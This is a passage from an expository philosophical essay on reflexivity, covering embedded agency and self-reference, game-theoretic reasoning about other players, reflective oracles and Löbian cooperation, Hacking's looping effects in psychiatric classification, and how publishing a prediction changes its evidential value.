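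Myerson defends the full-knowledge assumption as a starting point. He grants that ignorance and inconsistency are common, but points out that a social scientist could explain almost anything by appealing to them. He would therefore first ask how much rationality and intelligence can explain, and add particular mistakes when the evidence requires them. This approach is sensible where people have had many chances to correct their forecasts, but riskier after a change of policy, when an economist most wants a prediction and people have had the least time to learn. In the inflation example, the model that assumes people already know the new policy predicts 6 percent unemployment from the first day, but unemployment may stay at 8 percent for several years before falling to that level.

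## How reflexivity differs from self-reference and from modelling other agents

In a model with rational expectations, people know the economist's theory, anticipate one another's behaviour, and belong to the economy they are forecasting. Any of these can occur without the others. They are easy to confuse because in each case a representation affects what it represents. To tell them apart, we can ask who holds the representation, what it represents, and how one affects the other.

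In self-reference, an agent reasons about a world that contains it, and its own thinking and actions affect that world. Players who model one another hold beliefs about each other's choices and beliefs, and respond to what they expect of each other. In reflexivity, an observer has a theory about some agents, the agents hold beliefs about that theory, and their response affects how well the theory does.

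### An agent inside the world it models

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about himself because he isn't in it. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change, so her next decision is itself a fact about that world. Alexei represents theories such as AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every environment that a computer could simulate and picks the action with the highest expected reward. But no computer could run AIXI itself, so AIXI doesn't consider any environment that contains it.

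Emmy's first problem is the size of the model she would need. In *Embedded World-Models*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Demski and Garrabrant explain that a complete model of her world would have to include a complete model of Emmy, which would be as big as Emmy. A larger brain wouldn't help, because there would then be more of her to model. She might still know the true laws of physics and how the world began, since those could have short descriptions, but she could work out their consequences only roughly. This undermines ordinary Bayesian reasoning, in which an agent starts with a list of fully specified possible worlds and rules them out one by one.

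Her second problem is self-reference, which would remain even if she had unlimited memory. Her model is part of the world, so changing the model changes the world. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) discusses an example from Nate Soares. An agent can take one prize from a box, or use a very long calculation to crack the box open and take ten. The box destroys the prizes if it detects too much heat coming from the agent. Wyeth thinks the example is a poor objection to AIXI, since a real approximation of AIXI could learn from experience that heavy computing destroys the prizes. But the example shows that an agent's reasoning can change the outcome even if no one else knows what the agent thinks.

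A stranger case arises when an agent predicts its own choice. In Demski and Garrabrant's five-and-ten problem, an agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own program, which searches for proofs about what it would get from each choice. If it proves that taking the $5 pays more, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. If it searches for long enough, it takes the $5, even though the $10 is worth more.

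To see why, let S be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing". Suppose there is a proof of S. The agent finds it and takes the $5, which makes the first half of S true. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the $10, and in standard logic "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. A proof of S would therefore make S true, and the agent's logic can show this. According to Löb's theorem, a logical system that can prove "if there is a proof of S, then S is true" can also prove S. So there is a proof of S, and the agent finds it.

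An agent that uses probabilities has a different difficulty. If it is certain that it will take the $5, it gives taking the $10 a probability of zero, so calculating what it would get from the $10 means dividing zero by zero. Wyeth studied an agent that predicts its own actions as well as its observations, and never gives any finite history a probability of zero. This avoids the division, but such an agent may not trust itself. He describes an agent that swims very well and wants to cross to another island, but isn't sure it would choose to swim once in the water. It may therefore stay on the shore and never find out. Wyeth offered a theorem that enough self-trust leads to nearly optimal behaviour, but he later marked it as broken.

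### Players who reason about one another

Novikov, Korepanov and Chkhartishvili (2018), in *Reflexion in mathematical models of decision-making*, distinguish two kinds of "reflexion": thinking about one's own beliefs, and thinking about other people's beliefs and ways of deciding. Although the term resembles "reflexivity", neither kind requires an observer's theory. Beliefs of the second kind can nest without end, since Ann may have a belief about what Bob believes she believes. They call Bob as Ann imagines him a "phantom agent", who exists only in her mind but affects what she does.

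A number-guessing game shows how this works. Each of many players picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Level-0 players pick at random, so their picks average 50. A level-1 player assumes that everyone else is at level 0 and picks two-thirds of 50, or about 33. A level-2 player assumes that the others are at level 1 and picks about 22. Each further level multiplies the number by two-thirds, which leaves only 0 unchanged, and 0 is the Nash equilibrium. When Rosemarie Nagel ran the game in the 1990s, first guesses averaged about 37, with clusters near 33 and 22. The best pick was therefore about 24, and anyone who picked 0 lost.

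Camerer, Ho and Chong, in *Behavioural Game Theory*, use a model in which each player expects the others to be a mixture of all the levels below her own. The levels follow a Poisson distribution, which depends only on the average level. If the average level is 1.5, a level-2 player thinks that 40 percent of the others are at level 0 and 60 percent at level 1. She expects the average pick to be 40, so she picks about 27. Camerer, Ho and Chong fitted the model to 2,558 choices from three sets of experiments with other games, in which players received no feedback. The best estimate of the average level was 0.8 in one set and 2.2 in another. In the third it was 8.4, but estimates for individual games in that set ranged from below 2 to above 20.

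"A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games" suggests that people stop after a few steps of reasoning about one another because each step strains working memory and because they doubt that others are rational. Each player in the model thinks that she reasons further than anyone else, which can't be true of everyone. In equilibrium, by contrast, players' beliefs about one another are correct.

None of these players needs to have heard a theory of the game. Suppose instead that an economist publishes a forecast P of the average, and everyone believes it and picks two-thirds of P. The reaction function is R(P) = 2P/3, and the only forecast that comes true is 0. If the economist first publishes 50 and then publishes each round's result as the next forecast, the averages run 33, 22, 15. Players at levels 1, 2 and 3 would pick the same numbers, but a level-3 player reaches 15 in a single round by working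 out what the others will pick, while the economist's public reaches it over three rounds by responding only to the forecasts.

### Four cases

The lone agent with the two notes is a case of self-reference only. There are no other agents for it to model, and nobody has a theory about it. Its proof is about itself, and its choice makes the proof correct.

Agents can model each other without their behaviour being reflexive. Suppose two children who know nothing of game theory are playing hide-and-seek. The girl avoids the wardrobe because she thinks her brother will look there first, and he looks under the bed because he thinks she will have thought of that. If a psychologist watches through a hidden camera and writes down a prediction, the children behave just as they would have without it.

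The girl does have to think about herself a little, since she thinks about what her brother expects of her. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) argue that this pushes agents towards embedded agency, because an agent must allow for others' predictions of it to predict them accurately, and so has a reason to model itself as part of the world. Their agents predict their own actions along with everything else, and treat those actions as evidence of what similar agents will do. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When one of these agents plays against an exact copy of itself, it expects the copy to decide as it does, so it cooperates.

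But a player can model others without going this far. At level 1, she doesn't think about their view of her. At level 2, she needs only a rough picture of herself as an opponent might see her, and she chooses by finding her best reply, without first predicting what it will be. Modelling others therefore doesn't require self-modelling, though self-modelling becomes more useful as players predict one another better.

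The third case is the economist and the wheat growers. The economist doesn't grow or sell wheat, so he has no decision of his own to predict. His forecast becomes part of the market, but he can treat it as a single number in the reaction function. The growers don't have to think about one another either, because each can believe the forecast, look at his own land and decide what to plant.

Growers who do think about one another respond differently. In the market where the price is 12 − 0.5P when they expect P, suppose the economist publishes a forecast of 6. A grower who knows how the market works and thinks the others believe the forecast will expect a price of 9. If every grower reasons this way, the price is 7.5. In general, this extra step of reasoning changes the reaction function from 12 − 0.5P to 6 + 0.25P. A forecast of 8 still comes true, but a wrong forecast now moves the price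 only half as far from 8. An economist therefore needs to know how far growers reason about one another. These growers use the economist's theory to reject his forecast. Harel's definition excludes them because it requires them to believe the prediction, but their beliefs about the theory still affect its success.

In the fourth case, the economist trades in the market she describes. She plans to buy enough wheat after the harvest to raise the price by 1.5. If she forgets this and publishes 8, the price is 9.5. Once she includes her own purchases, the reaction function is 13.5 − 0.5P and the correct forecast is 9. But the growers know she will be buying, and that a buyer gains if they expect a high price and plant more. They therefore suspect her of exaggerating and subtract 1 from any figure she gives. If she publishes 9, they expect 8, and the price is 9.5 again. The correct forecast is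 now about 9.33.

This example has all three structures, and she can remove them separately. If she stops trading, she no longer has to predict her own purchases, and the growers have no motive of hers to suspect. If the growers don't know that she trades, they accept her figure as stated, but she still has to allow for her purchases and the growers' response. If she trades but publishes nothing, the growers go on expecting last year's price of 12, and only her own purchases complicate her forecast, which should be 7.5. If the amount she buys depends on the price she expects, she must also predict her own decision before making it, as the agent with the two notes tried to do.

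| | Who holds the representation | What it represents | What closes the loop | Who draws the distinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded agency | The agent | A world that contains the agent | The agent's own thinking and actions | Demski and Garrabrant separate embedded agents from agents outside their world |
| Modelling others | Each player | The other players' choices and beliefs | Each player's reply to what she expects | Novikov and colleagues separate thinking about others' beliefs from thinking about one's own |
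| Reflexivity | An observer has the theory, and its subjects hold beliefs about it | The subjects' behaviour | The subjects' response to the theory | Harel separates it from the observation effect; its separation from the two structures above is an inference from the definitions |

Some examples in the literature combine these structures. MIRI's essay illustrates self-reference with someone who wants to draw an accurate map of a road still under construction. The builders will see the map and build the road to prove it wrong. The essay explains the difficulty by pointing out that the map is part of the world it describes. This is true, but the example is also reflexive, because the builders know of a prediction about what they will do and act against it. If they never saw the map, it would still be part of the world, but the difficulty would disappear.

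### What has to agree with what

In the wheat market, a published number has to agree with the price it causes. Other solutions to these loops also require agreement, but between different things.

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) begins with two computer programs that play matching pennies, where one wins if the coins match and the other if they differ. Each program has unlimited computing power and can read the other's code. If neither chooses at random, they can't both predict correctly, any more than Holmes and Moriarty could. They also can't predict each other by running each other's code, because each would be running a program that runs its own code in turn, and neither would ever finish.

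Their solution is an imaginary device, called a reflective oracle, that any program can consult. It answers questions of the form "is the probability that program M outputs 1 greater than p?", including questions about programs that consult the same oracle. It must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, it can answer at random, with any odds.

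Suppose a program queries an oracle about whether the program will output 1 with probability above one half. The program outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. An oracle that always gave the same answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and at that probability the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

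Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle can answer every such question consistently. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) restates the proof in a simpler form, using a version of Kakutani's theorem, which extends Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to functions that map a point to a set of points. Agents that use a reflective oracle to choose their best actions play a Nash equilibrium, and every Nash equilibrium corresponds to some such oracle. The agents treat one another as ordinary parts of their environment, so self-reference and the modelling of other agents have the same solution here.

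This solution does not help a pollster if voters abandon a candidate as soon as the pollster's forecast reaches 50 percent. A program that consults the oracle receives only a yes or no, so its behaviour changes gradually as the odds of each answer change. Voters can read the published figure and respond abruptly to a small difference in it. The pollster could imitate the oracle by tossing a coin to decide whether to announce a win or a loss, but the announcements would be right only on average, like Perdomo's randomised forecasts.

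Agents that use reflective oracles still need unlimited computing power, so the oracles do not solve the size problem. They are also a poor model of reflexivity. An oracle resembles a public theory that its subjects consult, but it is correct by definition and the subjects never doubt it, which makes it closer to rational expectations. A theory that an economist publishes can be false, and growers can refuse to believe it even if it is true.

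Computer programs can also reach agreement without an oracle or any randomness. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) study what they call open-source game theory, in which programs read each other's code before choosing whether to cooperate or defect. One program, DUPOC, searches for a proof, up to a certain length, that its opponent will cooperate. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. When two copies play each other, each seems to need a proof about a proof about a proof, and so on. Critch and his coauthors asked roughly 100 computer science students and faculty what would happen, and about 95 percent guessed that the search would fail and both copies would defect.

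In fact, both cooperate if the length limit is large enough. If there were a short proof that they cooperate, the programs would find it and cooperate. By a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, it follows that such a proof exists. Löb's theorem leads the lone agent to take the wrong note, but here it leads to a better result for both players. A program called CUPOD follows the opposite rule, cooperating unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Although this rule sounds more trusting, two copies of CUPOD defect against each other for the same reason.

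Critch and colleagues call these results self-fulfilling prophecies, but they differ from a bank run in two ways. First, a bank run can start from a false belief, whereas DUPOC acts only on what it has proved. Second, a forecast of a run and a forecast of no run can each come true, but in these games an action has to agree with the existence of a proof of that action. For two copies of DUPOC, cooperation with a proof and defection without one seem to meet this requirement equally well, but the theorem rules out the second.

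They also suggest how two human institutions might do something similar. Each inspects the other's rules and culture, and both sign a document predicting that they will cooperate. If each has a policy of cooperating once it knows the other will, the prediction comes true. This case is reflexive because members of both institutions read a prediction about themselves and act on it. It is also less certain than the theorem. A member who distrusts the circular argument has no reason to expect cooperation, and Critch and colleagues leave open whether a formal proof this direct is possible.

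### Can a missile be a reflexive subject?

Some of these agents are programs, but whether a program can be a reflexive subject depends on what counts as a belief about a theory. Grünbaum raised a similar question in 1956, when he disputed Merton's claim that self-defeating and self-fulfilling predictions occur only in human affairs. In his example, which Harel quotes, a computer predicts that a homing missile will miss its target on its present course. The computer then sends new instructions, and the missile turns and hits the target. Grünbaum asked how this differs in principle from the wheat forecast.

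Buck replied that the missile obeys orders, whereas growers act on beliefs. Grünbaum responded in *Comments on Professor Roger Buck's Paper "Reflexive Predictions"* (1963) that Buck's account suited the social sciences, but that the missile was an objection to Merton. Buck concluded that they were engaged in "a polite exercise of talking past each other". Harel agrees, because each man's answer followed from his own definition.

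Still, Buck was right about the missile as Grünbaum described it, though not because it is a machine. Suppose a minister reads the wheat price forecast and orders growers to plant less. The forecast fails, but the growers may never have heard of it. Only the minister acted on a belief about the forecast, so the growers are in the same position as the missile.

Now suppose that the computer sends the missile its prediction instead of a new course, and the missile works out what to do. It turns if its goal is to hit the target and carries on if its goal is to fly past. Growers respond to a forecast in the same way, since their response depends on both the forecast and their goals. An order to turn left by three degrees, by contrast, produces the same turn whatever the missile's goal. The prediction fails for the same reason as the wheat forecast, whether or not the missile has beliefs. Some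 philosophers would say that even this missile has none, because they think belief requires consciousness or a wider understanding of the world. But it makes sense to count it as a reflexive subject when the purpose is to explain a theory's success.

Harel separates two claims that earlier writers treated as one. The first is that reflexivity occurs only in the human and social sciences. He rejects it because people can respond to predictions from any science, as the engineer in his story does by deflecting the asteroid. His other example is the snow leopard, which many scientists some decades ago expected to become extinct soon. Governments and other organisations responded with conservation work, and in 2017 the International Union for Conservation of Nature stopped classing it as endangered.

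The snow leopard is weaker evidence than Harel suggests. The 2017 assessment moved it only to the next category, "vulnerable", and scientists involved said that its numbers were probably still falling, though more slowly than previously estimated. The original forecast may simply have been too pessimistic. It is also unclear whether such cases fit the definition of reflexivity, since neither leopards nor asteroids hold beliefs about the theories that describe them. Harel accepts these cases because he doesn't require the believers to be the things the prediction is about, but they can be explained even with that requirement. A forecast that leopards will die out assumes that people will go on hunting them and taking over their land, and a forecast that an asteroid will hit assumes that nobody will deflect it. Both are partly forecasts about people, and people changed what they did. Harel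 is therefore right that reflexivity can affect a theory in zoology or physics, but it does so through what the forecast assumes about agents.

The second claim is that reflexivity occurs only where human beings are involved. Harel thinks this is true in fact but not in principle, since aliens, other animals, robots or advanced AI systems could react to a prediction. His reason is that humans are the only known beings that act on beliefs to achieve their goals. That is too strong, since many researchers think apes and some birds do so. His conclusion about animals still holds, but because a reflexive subject needs a belief about a theory. A jay may believe there is food under a stone, but it has no beliefs about what an ornithologist predicts it will do.

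Harel is more cautious about AI systems and leaves open whether they are agents in the relevant sense. Some trading programs already read economic news and trade on it. If one of them reads a forecast of how trading programs will behave and changes its trades to make more money, it does what the second missile does, and the forecast will be wrong whether or not the program has beliefs. Whether reflexivity is still confined to humans then depends on whether this behaviour is enough for belief.

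## How classifications change the people classified

A theory can also affect its subjects through its categories, even if it predicts nothing about them. For example, patients who receive a new psychiatric diagnosis may come to see themselves differently and behave differently as a result. If enough of them do, the diagnosis no longer describes them accurately, and psychiatrists have to revise it.

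Hacking called this the looping effect, and the sociologist Anthony Giddens described a similar two-way traffic as the "double hermeneutic". Khalidi (2010), in *Interactive Kinds*, breaks the loop into five steps:

1. Experts introduce a concept of a kind of person, with a label.
2. They classify certain people under it and treat them accordingly.
3. Some of these people come to identify with the category, whether consciously or not.
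4. They become more distinct from other people, often by acquiring new characteristics.
5. Experts notice the new characteristics and revise the category or their beliefs about it.

The revised category then applies to people in its turn, and the loop can start again.

### Multiple personality

One of Hacking's main examples is multiple personality, a condition in which someone seems to switch between distinct personalities, or "alters". It was very rare until about 1972. In *Severals*, Hacking (1992) mentions some nineteenth-century anecdotes, a small flurry of cases in France after 1875, and a few more in America after 1900. A reviewer in the London Review of Books recalled a 1970s textbook that put the rate at one person in a million. North America then had what one psychiatrist called an epidemic, and in 1980 the American Psychiatric Association made multiple personality an official diagnosis.

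The therapists who treated these patients had a theory that alters split off to protect the patient from memories of abuse. According to *Laying out the moods*, in the London Review of Books, they encouraged the alters to "come out" and take part in the treatment. Their vocabulary gave patients a new way to behave. In a passage Khalidi quotes, Hacking observes that a patient who would once have had mood swings could now be "switching to a persecutor alter".

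Patients changed accordingly. Doctors found three personalities in "Eve", the subject of a 1957 book and film. She later rejected those doctors, joined the multiple personality movement, developed 22 personalities and memories of child abuse, and went on the lecture circuit, according to another review in the London Review of Books. Cooper (2004), in *Why Hacking is wrong about human kinds*, adds that when patients with animal personalities, or personalities of the opposite sex, began to appear on American chat shows, more and more patients developed similar symptoms, and some of them barked.

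Experts then came to expect many alters instead of two or three, and in 1994 the American Psychiatric Association renamed the condition dissociative identity disorder. The Cosmos Institute's *Making and Breaking Human Kinds* attributes the new name to a wish to prevent mistaken diagnoses, and says that recorded cases then fell sharply. David Spiegel, a psychiatrist who worked on the revision, said instead that the name changed because these patients had failed to form one whole personality and did not really have several.

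The growing number of cases is weak evidence of a loop, because doctors may have begun to recognise patients they had previously missed or diagnosed with something else. Eve's history is better evidence because she was the same woman throughout, but she is only one patient, and she had changed doctors as well as beliefs. The spread of new symptoms is stronger evidence still, because doctors could have overlooked a subtle condition for decades but would have noticed a symptom as obvious as barking.

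People can also resist a label. In Khalidi's example, some people classified as child abusers reject the label and change their behaviour until it no longer applies. In gay liberation, the people classified went further and took over the category, changing what it meant.

People may even accept a classification at first and resist it later. *Capricious Kinds* (Laimann 2020) summarises Hacking's account of schizophrenia, in which doctors at first treated hearing voices as a minor symptom that was not specific to the illness. Patients therefore reported voices freely, and about thirty years later psychiatrists made voices a major criterion for the diagnosis. When people came to want to avoid the diagnosis, patients stopped reporting voices, and psychiatrists gave the symptom less weight. Psychiatrists may also have favoured voices as a criterion because they are easy to ask about, and reports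 may also have declined because the antipsychotic drugs introduced in the 1950s made many patients hear fewer voices.

### Interactive and indifferent kinds

In philosophy, a "kind" is a group whose members share properties that tend to occur together, such as gold, tigers or people with measles. Hacking called a kind interactive if its members change in response to how people classify them, and indifferent if they don't. Quarks are indifferent, because labelling a quark doesn't change how it behaves. He concluded that natural scientists study stationary targets, whereas "the targets of the social sciences are on the move". What psychiatrists learn about people with a diagnosis today may therefore be false of people with the same diagnosis in thirty years.

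Hacking later allowed that a kind can be both indifferent and interactive. Autism may have a biological cause that is indifferent to what anyone calls it, while the common picture of an autistic person affects autistic people and their families, who in turn affect that picture. Tsou (2025), in *Hacking on Looping Effects and Kinds of People*, explains that Hacking borrowed the philosopher Hilary Putnam's distinction between what a word refers to and the stereotype that goes with it.

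### Can a looping kind be a natural kind?

In his earlier work, Hacking argued that kinds of people cannot be natural kinds, which are the kinds scientists rely on for laws, explanations and predictions, such as chemical elements and biological species. Cooper accepts that people respond to classification but denies that Hacking's conclusion follows. Only people are affected by their own ideas about how others describe them, just as only bacteria are affected by antibiotics, yet nobody infers that bacteria do not form natural kinds. Hacking would have to show that being changed by ideas matters more than being changed by antibiotics.

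One possible reason to deny that these are natural kinds is that they change quickly, which makes them hard to generalise about. Cooper replies that bacteria and viruses also mutate quickly, and that a fast-changing kind would still be a natural kind, only a less useful one. Another possible reason is that dependence on ideas makes a kind subjective. Cooper points out that a woman who diets because of pictures in magazines really does lose weight, whereas the first Miss World looks plump to modern viewers even though her photograph has not changed. Only the second case shows that a category is subjective, and the patients who barked are like the woman who dieted.

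Hacking also argued from Elizabeth Anscombe's idea that an action is intentional only "under a description". He inferred that a new description makes it logically possible to have new intentions, and so to be a new kind of person. Cooper answers that Anscombe meant only that we intend an action in some respects and not in others. A caveman with no language can bang flints together intending to make a fire rather than a noise. Cooper makes an exception for acts such as marrying and promising, which require particular words. For most other categories, she says, a description may cause people to act in a new way, but they could have acted that way without it.

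As Cooper says, her argument does not challenge looping itself, and reflexivity requires only a causal link. Her reply about speed also concedes an important point to Hacking, that a natural category can be useless. Such a category would be little help to a psychiatrist who wants to know whether last decade's findings apply to this decade's patients.

Khalidi disputes a different claim, that only human kinds are interactive. In his example, people picked out some wolves as tamer than others and bred from them, perhaps without a deliberate plan. Over many generations the animals became tamer still, until people needed new categories for dogs and then for breeds of dog. Tsou adds the case of cannabis. After governments classified it as an illegal drug, growers moved it indoors and bred much stronger strains. Botanists now disagree about whether it is one species or three.

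Hacking had answered such examples by arguing that classifying microbes as harmful does nothing to them by itself, since "it is the vaccine that kills, not our words". But as Khalidi points out, a psychiatric category also does nothing until somebody uses it. Hacking also argued that microbes and animals don't know how we classify them. Khalidi replies that a loop doesn't require awareness, and that some of the people in Hacking's own examples lack it too.

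Khalidi is right about looping in general, but his examples do not show reflexivity in dogs, because a wolf has no beliefs about the difference between tame and wild animals. He grants that awareness usually speeds up the loop, so people can change within a few years while a species changes over generations.

Tsou objects that Hacking conflates two claims, that classifications change people and that experts must then revise the classifications. A diagnosis of HIV can change a patient's whole life, but doctors don't have to redefine HIV because patients feel stigmatised. A loop can occur only if many of the people classified change in a similar way, and if the change concerns something the category is about. Tsou thinks this happens far less often than Hacking suggested, and hardly ever when a category picks out a stable biological condition. In *Reactive natural kinds and varieties of dependence*,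 Fagerberg (2022) asks when a disease is itself reactive and when it is only associated with a social kind.

Depression falls somewhere between HIV and multiple personality. Tsou cites cross-cultural research that found a common core of sadness, anxiety, lack of energy and feelings of worthlessness, although patients in China more often complain of headaches and dizziness, while Western patients more often report guilt. He takes uniformity across cultures as a measure of how far biology determines a disorder. This measure is imperfect because psychiatrists in different countries may have learned to look for the same symptoms.

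Tsou counts schizophrenia among the disorders that don't loop because he thinks it has a stable biological basis. But he defines looping as revising a classification in response to changes in the people classified. If Hacking's history of hearing voices is right, schizophrenia has looped by that definition. Its diagnostic criteria can change even if its biological basis doesn't, because doctors diagnose it partly from what patients choose to tell them.

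### When a stable category misleads

Laimann thinks that both sides have focused on the wrong property. They assume that scientists can study a kind if its members change slowly enough for theories to catch up. But biologists study bacteria very successfully, even though a single bacterium of some strains can grow within thirty hours into a population in which every base pair of the genome has mutated thirty times. They succeed because they understand how bacteria change and can control laboratory conditions.

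A category may be stable and still mislead. If people believe that women are naturally unsuited to some kind of work, they will educate girls differently and hire fewer women. Women will then have less skill and experience in that work, which seems to confirm the belief. Laimann argues that such a loop can be worse for science than one that destabilizes the category. When patients stop fitting a diagnosis, psychiatrists can see that something is wrong, but when people fit a category neatly, nobody has a reason to ask why.

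Laimann traces the difficulty to what she calls hybrid kinds, which combine a base kind, the properties that define the category, with a status kind, the social position people occupy because others recognise them as members. In her main example, sex is the base and gender, understood as a social position, is the status. A researcher who attends only to the base will mistake effects of the status for effects of the base, and will be unable to foresee some of the members' behaviour. Laimann calls such kinds "capricious". Multiple personality seems to fit her account. Nobody could have predicted from a list of symptoms that patients would start barking, but someone who knew what chat shows and therapists rewarded might have.

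Her argument supports a warning about looping kinds but does not rule out a science of them, because the kinds are capricious only relative to what researchers understand. Feminists have already separated sex from gender, and once researchers know that a category has two parts, they can ask which part produces a given difference.

### How a label reaches a person

Hacking described classifications that change people when the people classified, or those around them, know about the classifications, and when institutions use them. A classification can change someone in any one of these ways alone. Suppose a school psychologist diagnoses a boy with an attention disorder. If she tells only the boy, he may give up on long books because he thinks he can't concentrate. If she tells only his teachers, they may set him shorter tasks, so he gets less practice. If she tells neither but records the diagnosis,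 and this automatically places him in a smaller class, the class may change him. His beliefs about the diagnosis matter only in the first case.

In several of Hacking's examples, classification affects people by the other routes. A young autistic child may never learn of the diagnosis but still respond to parents who know it. Women refugees who speak no English may come to share certain characteristics because officials treat them as a group. Hacking also reports one researcher's conjecture that most patients with multiple personality were women because men with the condition ended up in prison instead of hospital. If so, institutions helped to produce a sex difference that looked like a feature of the illness.

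A case can be reflexive only if the person classified is aware of the label, and even then it is hard to tell whether the case is reflexive. Suppose a patient has never heard of multiple personality but notices that her therapist becomes more attentive when she speaks in a different voice. She may do it more often, as a dog learns to sit for a reward. If instead she believes that people with her symptoms have hidden alters and starts looking for her own, she is acting on a belief about the theory. Most patients in therapy probably did some of both, so multiple personality is clearer evidence of looping than of reflexivity. But patients who copied symptoms from television presumably got the idea before a therapist could reward it.

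### Patients and growers

A price forecast changes wheat growers' beliefs about which crop will pay, but not their goal of earning a living. Accepting a diagnosis changes a patient's beliefs about herself and can change her goals too. A patient diagnosed with multiple personality may attribute a bad mood to an alter (another personality), search her past for abuse that would explain it, and hope to unite her alters, an aim she would hardly have had before she heard of them.

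The wheat price moves only if many growers respond, but one patient can change on her own, even if experts won't revise the diagnosis until many others have changed. Diagnoses don't lie on a scale as prices do, so the experts have no equation to solve, and the proof that a correct public forecast exists doesn't apply to diagnoses. Some categories nevertheless hold true once people accept them, because those people come to fit them. Laimann's example of men and women shows that this fit is no evidence that the category was accurate before people accepted it.

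Some people do respond to a label by calculating, as growers do. Cooper notes that classifications often bring institutional benefits or disadvantages, so people have a motive to change how others classify them. Someone may exaggerate his symptoms to qualify for a disability payment, or hide the voices he hears to avoid a diagnosis of schizophrenia. His view of himself need not change, and he still hears the voices. If psychiatrists conclude from his silence that the illness has changed, they will revise the definition even though only the reports have changed.

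## Testing a theory that its subjects know

When patients stop reporting voices, a psychiatrist can't tell from the reports alone whether the illness has changed. Similarly, an economist who publishes a prediction and sees it come true can't tell from the outcome alone whether the theory behind it is right. Smith's bank failed as predicted, even though the economist's theories were worthless.

Kopec asks how much evidence a success like this provides. On the approach he uses, an observation supports a theory if it is more probable when the theory is true than when it is false, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strong the support is. Publishing a prediction can change both probabilities, so a prediction that comes true may be no evidence for the theory, evidence against it, or stronger evidence than if it had been kept private.

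### What a bank failure can show

Suppose a theory implies that borrowers will fail to repay most loans of a certain kind, and that Smith's bank has made so many of these loans that it should fail within a year. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the theory after the bank fails is

P(T|F) = P(F|T)P(T) / [P(F|T)P(T) + P(F|not T)P(not T)],

where T means that the theory is true and F that the bank fails. If the theory starts with a probability of 0.5, this is simply P(F|T) divided by the sum of P(F|T) and P(F|not T). The figures in the table are illustrative.

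| Response to the prediction | Chance of failure if the theory is true | Chance of failure if it is false | Probability of the theory after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody hears it | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| Depositors panic | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| A regulator steps in | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.25 |
| Other banks offer to lend | 0.9 | 0.05 | about 0.95 |

A theory might predict that a bank will fail because its loans are bad. If the bank fails and nobody heard the prediction, the failure supports the theory, although banks sometimes fail for other reasons. If depositors heard the prediction and panicked, they would have withdrawn their money whether the loans were good or bad, so the failure is not evidence about the loans.

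In the third case, the regulator sends inspectors. If they find that the loans are bad, the regulator usually puts in enough money to keep the bank open. If the loans are sound, it does nothing, but news of the inspection frightens depositors and often causes a run. A failure is now a sign that the inspectors found nothing wrong, so the theory's probability drops to 0.25. If the bank had survived, the probability would have risen to about 0.67, even though the theory's prediction would have been false.

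In the fourth case, other banks examine the loans. If the loans are bad, nobody will lend to Smith, and his bank fails about as often as it would have in private. If the loans are sound, the other banks lend him whatever cash he needs, which also protects him from misfortunes that might otherwise have ruined him. The bank can therefore fail almost only in the way the theory describes.

The regulator and the lenders both make a failure less likely overall, yet one response turns a failure into evidence against the theory and the other makes it stronger evidence in favour. So we can't work out how a response changes the evidence just from knowing whether a prediction is self-fulfilling or self-defeating. Kopec makes the same point with self-fulfilling predictions. Three voters, A, B and C, each toss a coin to choose between candidates X and Y. An analyst hypothesises that A will vote for X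 and predicts that X will win. If she keeps the prediction private, X wins with a probability of 3/4 if the hypothesis is true and 1/4 if it is false, a ratio of 3. If she announces it and B decides to vote for X in response, the probabilities rise to 1 and 1/2, and the ratio falls to 2. The announcement also helps X in Kopec's two other versions, but the ratio becomes 3/4 in one and 4 in the other.

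Bayes' rule still holds, but the economist would misapply it if he used the private probabilities for a public prediction. He would raise his confidence in the theory to 0.75 after a panic that should have left it at 0.5. Before he can test his theory with the right probabilities, he needs another one that predicts how depositors, regulators and other banks respond to the prediction.

Kopec shows that the ratio is exactly 1 when a prediction is strongly self-fulfilling, meaning that publishing it is enough to make it true even if it would otherwise have been false. Checking whether the predicted event happens therefore can't test the hypothesis, but other evidence may. The economist can find out whether the borrowers repaid their loans, which a run on the bank does little to affect. And if he somehow learned that the bank would have survived had he said nothing, this would count heavily against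 his theory. On the figures for the private case, the theory's probability would fall from 0.5 to 0.125.

A correct public forecast can also be uninformative when nobody panics. In the two wheat markets compared earlier, where the price is 12 − 0.5P or 20 − 1.5P, a published forecast of 8 comes true in both, so publishing it doesn't help an economist learn which market he is in. If he publishes 6, the price will be 9 in the first market and 11 in the second. He can therefore learn how strongly growers respond only by publishing a forecast he knows will be wrong. Growers who trust him then plant less than they would have wanted to.

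### Subjects who guess the hypothesis

Laboratory subjects can learn the prediction even if nobody tells them. In *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, Orne (1962) used the term "demand characteristics" for all the cues that convey the experimenter's hypothesis to a subject. They include campus rumours, how the experimenter recruits volunteers, and the procedure itself. For example, if subjects take the same test before and after a treatment, any student will realise that the experimenter expects a change.

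Orne, who studied hypnosis at Harvard Medical School, wanted a task so pointless that people would refuse to do it unless hypnotised. He gave each subject about 2,000 sheets of random digits, each sheet requiring 224 additions, took away the subject's watch and said he would return eventually. Subjects were still working five and a half hours later, when the experimenter gave up. They also kept going for hours when a card told them to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces and start another. When asked later, they said they had thought it was an endurance test or something similar.

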